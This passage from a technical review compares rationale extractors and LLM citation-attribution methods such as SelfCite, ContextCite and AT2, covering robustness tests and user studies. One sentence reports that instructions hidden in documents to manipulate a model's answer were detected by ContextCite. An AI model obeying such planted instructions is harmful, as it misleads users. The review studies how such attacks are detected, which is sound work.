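| All marks | 83.4 | 64.1 | 76.0 |

With a tenth of the human-marked rationales, the method almost matches full supervision on FEVER. It does far worse on BoolQ. People often marked runs of up to six BoolQ sentences that make sense only together, but the inference model evaluates each sentence separately.

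Yeo and colleagues leave out faithfulness scores because they assume that a predictor restricted to the rationale is faithful. Such a predictor indeed cannot use text outside the rationale. But the selector's targets come from a separate model that imitates annotators, so a high F1 shows how well that imitation worked, not whether the selector found the sentences by checking the claim or by a shortcut that happens to work on FEVER.

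### Testing the selector from outside

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* supports its criticism of opaque selectors with a construction and an experiment. Like the first attack on EVAL-X, the construction starts with a classifier that labels the full text and a rule that keeps the words most typical of that label, in this case three. A neural selector then learns to imitate both steps at once. This selector looks like any other extractor and its selections look reasonable, but the classifier hidden inside it makes every decision.

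The paper argues that a selector should collect evidence for all labels without bias and let the predictor weigh it. Nobody can check whether a selector does this without understanding the selector.

A selector shows a modest form of understanding if it reacts sensibly to small changes in the text. To test this, Zheng, Booth, Shah and Zhou trained HardKuma and the 2016 design on sentences about films and replaced one word at a time with a near-synonym, such as "slice" for "piece" in "piece of action moviemaking". Five graduate students checked 100 replacements and judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged. In all 91, they thought the original rationale still fitted. The researchers then counted only replacements that left the model's prediction unchanged.

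| | HardKuma | 2016 design |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, five classes | 47.3% | 43.3% |
| Replacements that changed the rationale | 33.5% | 22.6% |
| Changes located at the replaced word itself | 29.6% | 78.3% |

The last row is the most troubling. In HardKuma, most changes affected other words, often five or more places away. But about three-quarters of HardKuma's altered rationales, and nearly all of the other model's, differed by a single word. When two words are about equally useful, a small change can easily make the selector switch between them. An altered rationale is still the text that the predictor received, so the test measures how predictable the selector is, not whether the exclusion guarantee holds.

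In a small user study, four graduate students with machine learning knowledge looked at ten examples of real selections before and after a replacement. Each then chose between a real and a mismatched pair in 20 further cases. They got 45 of 80 right, or 56 per cent, where guessing gives 50. With so few participants, the result is compatible with a true rate of about two in three, so it rules out a good understanding of the selector but not a slight one.

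Zheng and colleagues also reject Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to predict first and select the rationale afterwards. They want the rationale to come first, and they object that the search for contrastive rationales runs the model on sentences with gaps, where its output may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg had already partly addressed this problem by including randomly highlighted texts in their predictor's training.

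### Inserted text that should not matter

An extractor should have the practical advantage of being able to leave out irrelevant text. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* by adding a sentence to each test input. To a positive review of a beer's appearance, they added "The tea looks horrible." For a claim or question, they added an altered copy, such as "Jason Bourne was unmarried" for "Jennifer Lopez was married". They compared an ordinary BERT classifier with two extractors, the information bottleneck and SPECTRA. The table gives accuracy (F1 for SQuAD) before and after the insertion, averaged over insertions at the start and the end.

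| Dataset | Full text | Bottleneck | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD (question answering) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer, appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that extractors are generally more robust on four of the five tasks because they lose fewer points. But extractors often score lower before the insertion, so they have fewer points to lose. After the insertion, both extractors clearly outperform the full-text model only on beer reviews. The full-text model still scores highest on SQuAD, and all three models are within a point of one another on MultiRC.

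On hotel reviews, the bottleneck selected the adjective in 98.5 per cent of cases when the added sentence was "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", and in half of cases when the adjective was "old" or "new". The selector had learned which words matter for cleanliness but not to check what they describe. On beer reviews, the bottleneck selected "horrible" or "fabulous" in 20.5 per cent of cases. On SQuAD, adding the sentence at the end lowered the bottleneck's F1 from 77.1 to 72.1, and adding it at the start lowered it to 40.9.

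Training with human marks made the extractor better at finding evidence but worse at ignoring the inserted distraction. On MultiRC, its overlap with the marked sentences rose from 15.8 to 36.1, but the share of inserted sentences it selected also rose, from 35.8 to 58.7 per cent. Accuracy after the insertion was almost the same with marks (63.7) as without (63.6). A simpler kind of supervision worked better. Chen and colleagues put two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalized the selector for keeping them, which raised the bottleneck's accuracy after the insertion on FEVER from 82.6 to 87.0.

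Tests that add distracting text to the input have been suggested as a measure of how much the rationale matters to the decision. They reveal problems that overlap scores miss, but a correct label under attack doesn't prove that the rationale is faithful, since a selector that makes the decision itself might also ignore the added text. Conversely, if the rationale for a hotel review includes "dirty" from a sentence about a car, the user can at least see the mistake.

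*Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) tests attacks that aim to change a model's rationale instead of its predicted label, and reports that existing extractors are vulnerable to them on all five datasets tested.

### Whether rationales help people

Almost every training objective encourages short rationales, on the assumption that people understand them more easily. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* They trained five versions of an extractor to keep 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent of a film review, and compared their rationales with random text of the same length from the same review.

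The study used 100 reviews and 110 workers from Mechanical Turk. Workers saw only the kept words, with dots of random length in place of the rest, and guessed whether the full review was positive or negative. No worker saw the same review twice, so nobody could reconstruct it from several rationales.

When people saw 10 per cent of a review, they were right 61 per cent of the time with rationales and 63 per cent with random text. At greater lengths, rationales did better than random text, judging by the F1 scores for each kind of review.

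| Share kept | Negative reviews, rationale | Negative reviews, random | Positive reviews, rationale | Positive reviews, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of extra text levels off at around 40 per cent, more than the 10 to 30 per cent that most extractors keep on these reviews. They don't establish that random text is better than extracted rationales at 10 per cent, because their significance test (p = 0.02) compared the average label that people chose, not how often those labels were correct. It is safer to conclude that the shortest rationales gave people no measurable help.

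The study also doesn't show whether participants understood the model or only the review. The extractor had classified all 100 reviews correctly, so anyone who recognized the reviewer's opinion also predicted the model's output. People most need an explanation when the model is wrong, and the study included no such cases.

Opinions about rationales are more favorable than these results. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (2025) surveyed practitioners about a tool that shows which parts of the input led a language model to generate a piece of code. Of those surveyed, 84 per cent found it valuable for interpreting the model's output, and 81 per cent found it useful for inferring causes. But the survey measured their opinions and didn't test whether their inferences were right. The paper also found that the model's rationales differed greatly from those people gave for the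 same code.

In a stricter test, people predict what the model will do next. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants predicted a model's answer to a follow-up question and gave their reasons, first without and then with an explanation the model had written, rather than extracted, for its earlier answer. The explanations could help when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the follow-up. They were less useful when the follow-up changed a condition they didn't mention, because people then had no rule to apply. An extract doesn't state a rule, so someone who reads "minimal lace and low retention" beside a rating of 4 still has to guess what the model would output for a beer with plenty of lace and the same low retention.

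## Selecting evidence for large language models

Most extractors pass their selection to a small network or a BERT model that outputs a rating or a class. A large language model writes text instead, and people often use one to answer questions about a document supplied as its *context*. Many systems cite sentences from the context as evidence for each statement in the answer. These citations resemble rationales, but the model has usually received the entire document, so there is no exclusion guarantee. Only a separate test can show whether the cited sentences affected the answer.

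### What changes when the predictor writes text

A classifier gives its label a single probability. A language model gives one to every token, and the probability of a statement is the product of them all. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p(\text{statement} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_t \log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{context},\ \text{question},\ \text{earlier tokens})$$

Deletion tests for language models usually compare log probabilities, because the probability of a long statement is often too small to fall by much. If a statement has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, the whole statement has a probability of about 1 per cent. If deleting a sentence from the context makes one of those tokens ten times less likely, the statement's probability falls by only about one percentage point, but its log probability falls by 2.3, as it would for a statement of any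 length.

The earlier tokens include the answer so far. If the answer has already mentioned a beer's low retention, a later statement can repeat this even after the test deletes the source sentence. The test then underestimates that sentence's influence.

The model may also know the answer from its training data without needing the document. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) argue in *ContextCite* that an explanation should not link the statement to any part of the context in that case. They distinguish *contributive* attribution, which identifies the text that caused a statement, from *corroborative* attribution, which identifies text that supports it. If a model misreads "low retention" and writes that the foam lasts well, the misread phrase is the contributive source, and there is no corroborative source.

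Training the model on texts with words missing, as Hase and colleagues did, takes a lot of computation when the model has billions of parameters, and is impossible for users who can't change its weights. The methods below mostly delete whole sentences and run the model without further training. The remaining text is still ordinary prose, which is probably closer to what a language model was trained on than a review full of gaps, although a sentence that begins with "It" may lose its meaning if the sentence before it is deleted.

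### SelfCite: a reward from two deletions

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, train a language model to cite better, using its own probabilities as the reward. For a statement $r$, a context $C$ and a set of cited sentences $E$, they compute two quantities:

$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \text{ without } E)$$

$$\text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

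The drop is large if the model needs the cited sentences, and the hold is high if they are enough by themselves. In the sum, the full-context term cancels:

$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \text{ without } E)$$

The drop is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale, and the hold is sufficiency with its sign reversed. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness also cancels the full-text term, so the reward is essentially the two earlier scores combined. The table uses invented numbers to apply the reward to a statement with a probability of 0.5 given the full document.

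| Situation | Probability from cited text alone | Probability from the rest | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence contains the fact, and the model cites it | 0.4 | 0.05 | 2.08 |
| Two sentences contain the fact, and the model cites one | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Two sentences contain the fact, and the model cites both | 0.5 | 0.02 | 3.22 |
| The model cites the whole document | 0.5 | 0.02 | 3.22 |
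| The model knows the fact from training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The reward favours citing all the evidence, whereas joint training with a length penalty tends to keep only one of two equivalent phrases. The reward doesn't penalise citing too much, so it needs a separate length limit. When the model answers from memory, every citation scores about zero, so the reward doesn't favour any citation over another.

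SelfCite starts from LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B already trained on 45,000 examples to cite text. Each sentence in the document has a number, and the model writes the numbers of the relevant sentences after each statement.

1. For each statement, the model samples ten possible citations. Many are duplicates, and on average 4.8 different ones remain.
2. The system computes the reward for each and keeps the best. It excludes citations of more than 384 tokens unless they consist of a single sentence.
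3. For 2,000 questions, it pairs the original answer with a copy that has the better citations.
4. The model trains on these pairs with SimPO, a method that makes the preferred version more likely relative to the rejected one. Afterwards, it can cite better without sampling ten candidates.

The preferred citations were slightly longer on average, so the model could learn to cite more text rather than better text. Chuang and colleagues prevented this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until the lengths matched. Without this step, the average citation grew from 106 to 153 tokens, and the citation F1 score fell from 71.5 to 60.5 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages. Training on 8,000 pairs instead of 2,000 didn't help either, giving an F1 score of 64.4 and an average length of 195 tokens.

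Like the 2016 extractor, SelfCite samples selections and reinforces the good ones. But it computes all the rewards before a round of training begins, so the model that scores the citations can't learn a code during that round. This removes the feedback loop that causes degeneration.

The SelfCite paper tested its method on LongBench-Cite, a collection of five long-document tasks. GPT-4o assessed whether the cited text supported each statement (recall) and whether each citation was relevant (precision).

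| System | Citation F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 19.7 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | 40.4 | 174 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.6 | 220 |
| ContextCite, 32 deletions | 64.3 | 93 |
| ContextCite, 256 deletions | 68.9 | 101 |
| LongCite-8B, the starting model | 73.8 | 84 |
| SelfCite, best of ten | 77.5 | 93 |
| SelfCite, preference training | 77.9 | 106 |
| SelfCite, both | 79.1 | 95 |
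| Claude Citations, a commercial service | 81.3 | 89 |

Both halves of the reward contribute to the gain. On HotpotQA, choosing the best of ten candidate citations by the drop alone raised F1 from 64.1 to 66.6. Using the hold alone raised it to 67.0, and using the full reward raised it to 68.8. Always choosing the longest citation raised it to 65.1, so length explains only a small part of the gain. The answers stayed about as accurate as before (69.8 against 69.6), whereas select-then-predict systems usually lose accuracy.

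Chuang and colleagues describe the method as self-supervised, but only the preference training is. LongCite-8B first learned to cite from examples produced by larger commercial models. When the researchers replaced these with 11,000 examples labelled by ContextCite, the final F1 was 71.5, slightly below the LongCite-8B starting point.

The reward measures whether the model used the cited text (contributive attribution), while the benchmark uses GPT-4o to assess whether that text supports the statement (corroborative attribution). A model could get a perfect benchmark score by answering from memory and then finding sentences that agree. The 5.3-point gain therefore shows that the citations became more useful for checking an answer, but it doesn't establish how much more often they identify what the model used.

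### ContextCite: fitting a model to random deletions

ContextCite explains an answer after the model has written it, without training the model to cite. It resembles LIME but deletes sentences instead of words. In each of 32 to 256 runs, it keeps a random half of the sentences on average and records the probability $f$ of the original answer. It then fits a linear model to the results:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_j w_j v_j$$

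Here $v_j$ is 1 if sentence $j$ was in the context for that run and 0 otherwise, and the weight $w_j$ becomes the sentence's score. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression with a penalty on the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show an example with 98 sentences and only 32 runs. Ordinary regression could not determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, but LASSO can find a good solution if only a few sentences matter, and in this example two sentences accounted for most of the effect.

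Two tests evaluated the scores. The first deletes the highest-scoring sentences and measures how far the answer's log probability falls. The second makes new random deletions, adds up the scores of the remaining sentences each time, and checks whether the totals put the answer's probabilities in the right order. On summaries and two question-answering datasets, scores from 32 runs matched or beat those from attention weights, gradients, text similarity and deleting one sentence at a time.

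When two sentences contain the same fact, deleting either one alone leaves the fact in the text, so both get a score of zero. Random deletion removes both sentences in about a quarter of the runs, so both can get a positive weight.

Contributive scores can also reveal text that influenced an answer without supporting it. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents to manipulate the model's answer, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time.

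### Learning to predict deletion effects from attention

ContextCite needs at least 32 extra runs for every answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) replaces these runs with a formula fitted once for each language model. A transformer has many *attention heads*, components that each assign weights to the earlier tokens. Averaging these weights works for some models and fails for others, partly because heads serve different functions. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about field goals in a football match, one head focused on the relevant distances, while others focused on apparently unrelated text.

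The method, AT2, learns one coefficient θ for each head $h$ in each layer $l$:

$$\text{score}(\text{source}) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{l,h} \times \text{attention}_{l,h}(\text{source})$$

The attention term is the total weight that a head gives to the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the statement. To learn the coefficients θ, the researchers took 2,000 examples and ran 32 random deletions on each. They chose the θ that made the summed scores correlate most closely with the statement's logit-scaled probability. A new answer requires no deletions, because the model has already computed the attention weights.

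AT2 is an amortized explainer, like DiffMask, but has far fewer parameters to learn. It predicted the effects of deletions about as well as linear models fitted separately to each answer using many runs, including for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. The researchers also applied AT2 to a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, to find which parts of the reasoning influenced the final answer.

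The table compares the costs. A run here means one pass of the language model over a text.

| Method | Preparation | Cost of explaining a new answer |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCite, best of ten | A model that can already cite | About ten runs per statement (two per distinct candidate) |
| SelfCite, after training | The same, plus preference training on 2,000 pairs | Only writing the citation |
| ContextCite | None | 32 to 256 runs |
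| AT2 | About 64,000 runs | Less than half a run |

Preparing AT2 takes as much compute as explaining 2,000 answers with ContextCite at 32 runs each, or 250 answers at 256 runs each. For more answers than that, AT2 takes less compute in total. But it needs access to the model's attention weights, while ContextCite needs only the probabilities of the answer.

The accuracy figures don't give a single ranking. Researchers designed ContextCite and AT2 to predict the effects of deletions and tested them on that. In the LongBench-Cite comparison, ContextCite and SelfCite explained answers from different models, and ContextCite's scores were converted into citations using a set of cut-offs. ContextCite's lower F1 may also be partly due to citing sentences that influenced an answer without supporting it.

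### Small extractors against a prompted language model

A language model can also do the original extraction task when prompted for a label and the words that justify it. In the N2R paper, Liu and colleagues compared their small extractor with two versions of llama-3.1-8b-instruct. One received a prompt with two solved examples, a positive and a negative review with their rationales. The other was fine-tuned on labels alone with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Their A2I paper reports identical llama scores for the N2R paper's four datasets and adds two more datasets, so the papers are not independent evidence about llama.

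The table gives F1 for overlap with human marks.

| Dataset | llama, two examples | llama, fine-tuned | N2R, 15% kept | FR with A2I, about 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 15.7 | 60.2 | 72.7 | 57.7 |
| Beer, aroma | 20.6 | 59.8 | 68.7 | 66.9 |
| Beer, palate | 16.4 | 50.4 | – | 62.6 |
| Hotel, location | 51.6 | 46.8 | – | 57.3 |
| Hotel, service | 48.3 | 53.3 | 48.6 | 47.7 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 41.1 | 39.9 | 39.8 | 39.4 |

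The small extractors clearly do better on aroma and palate, but the other beer scores overstate their advantage. The researchers gave the extractors a target length but gave llama none, because they considered language models bad at counting. The target length strongly affects the scores. FR with A2I scores 57.7 for appearance when it keeps 11 per cent of the text and 82.7 when it keeps 20 per cent. At 11 per cent, its recall is almost the same as that of the fine-tuned llama (46.5 and 46.2), but llama's precision is ten points higher, at 86.3. The fine-tuned llama was also more precise on the hotel reviews, though it selected fewer of the marked words.

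In one review, annotators marked "pours a rather crisp yellow almost orange with a thin head", and Llama selected only the words up to "orange". The omission lowers its recall, but few readers would call the selection a bad explanation.

The two-example prompt failed on beer reviews. Its precision for appearance was 15.4 per cent, and people had marked 18.5 per cent of the words, so choosing words at random would have done about as well. In one published output, llama was asked about a beer's appearance but described the tone of the whole review and quoted praise for the beer's balance and aftertaste. The researchers used a second model, gpt-3.5-turbo, to extract the quotations from llama's answers. The same approach worked far better on hotel reviews, so the beer scores may be low mostly because llama misidentified the aspect, which a clearer prompt might fix.

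The papers don't report Llama's accuracy on the labels, because many responses contained no label. After fine-tuning, about half of the responses on two hotel datasets lacked one. This is strange for a model trained on labels and raises doubts about the set-up.

Llama-3.1-8b, which Meta released in July 2024, was small even for its time. In the LongBench-Cite results, the 70-billion-parameter version scored twice as high as the 8-billion one at citing evidence, and GPT-4o scored more than three times as high. The comparison shows that a small trained extractor could compete with a small language model from 2024, but it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Overlap with human marks also doesn't test whether the quoted words determined llama's label.

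### When a quotation is evidence of use

A quotation that matches the document word for word is real, but the model may not have copied it from there. *GRACE* (2026) tested two small models on questions about Canadian law, with and without the text of the statute. One model averaged 1.8 quotations per answer with the statute and still gave 1.4 without it. The other gave more quotations without the statute (0.9) than with it (0.3). Without the statute, both models gave many more quotations that could not be traced to the law, but some of the first model's still matched it and must have come from what the model had learned earlier.

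Another check is whether the cited text supports the statement. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether the cited passages together imply a sentence in the answer. If the full input implies the sentence but the cited passages don't, the procedure flags the sentence as relying on uncited input. This can expose an incomplete citation, but it would miss cases where a model uses one passage and cites another that says the same thing.

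Deletion tests check more directly whether a model uses the text it cites. SelfCite's drop measures how much less likely a statement becomes when the cited sentences are removed. *ProvenAI* (2026) removes each supplied document in turn and checks whether the answer or its citations change. It scores this separately from whether the answer is correct and whether the citations match the expected documents, since an answer can be correct and well cited without depending on the cited document. Removing a whole document is a coarser test than deleting only the quoted words, because a change may come from another part of the document. If nothing changes, the result is also ambiguous, since the model may have learned the fact in training or found it in another document.

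Tests that rerun the model also need a control. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) plants words from the model's own claim in one of the supplied passages, then reruns the model and checks whether it now cites that passage for the claim. If it does, the citation probably follows matching words and not the passage that originally led to the claim. An earlier version of the test counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared. But in the control runs, with nothing planted, the same words reappeared in 60 to 74 per cent of answers because the model had written them in the first place, so their reappearance is weak evidence that the planted passage had any effect.

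A quotation is good evidence that a model used the quoted text if removing that text, along with any passages that repeat it, makes the model's statement much less likely, and if removing other passages of similar length has a smaller effect. Even then, the test shows only that the quoted text affected the probability of that statement, and other text may have affected it too.

### A citation after the answer and a filter before it

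In SelfCite, the model writes each statement before its citation, so the citation can't influence that statement, though it may influence later ones. Training with the reward makes the citations better reflect which text mattered to the statement, but doesn't limit which text the model can use. Some other systems write the whole answer before searching the document for similar text to cite. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found that citations chosen this way matched the claims less closely than those from other methods, and noted that the most similar passage is not always the best evidence.

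A hard filter selects text before the model writes the answer, and the model receives nothing else from the document. ContextCite can serve as one:

1. The model answers from the full context.
2. ContextCite finds the sentences with the most influence on that answer.
3. The model answers again from those sentences alone.

Giving the language model only the selected passages improved its answers on both datasets that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested, probably because language models often overlook relevant facts in long documents. On HotpotQA, selecting passages with AT2 produced larger gains than selecting them with 32 deletions per answer, and the selection took less computation than one extra run of the model. The language model did not need retraining on fragments, unlike the predictor in a trained extractor.

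The second answer has an exclusion guarantee, but the filter depends on the first answer, which the model wrote from the full document. If a misleading sentence made that answer wrong, the filter will probably keep the sentence and drop the text that contradicts it. The model may then repeat the mistake from evidence that appears clean. This is much like a dominant selector, because the first run effectively decides the answer.

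The guarantee also covers only the document. A model can ignore the selected sentences and answer from what it learned in training. Users can check whether the sentences affected the answer by running the same question with no context.
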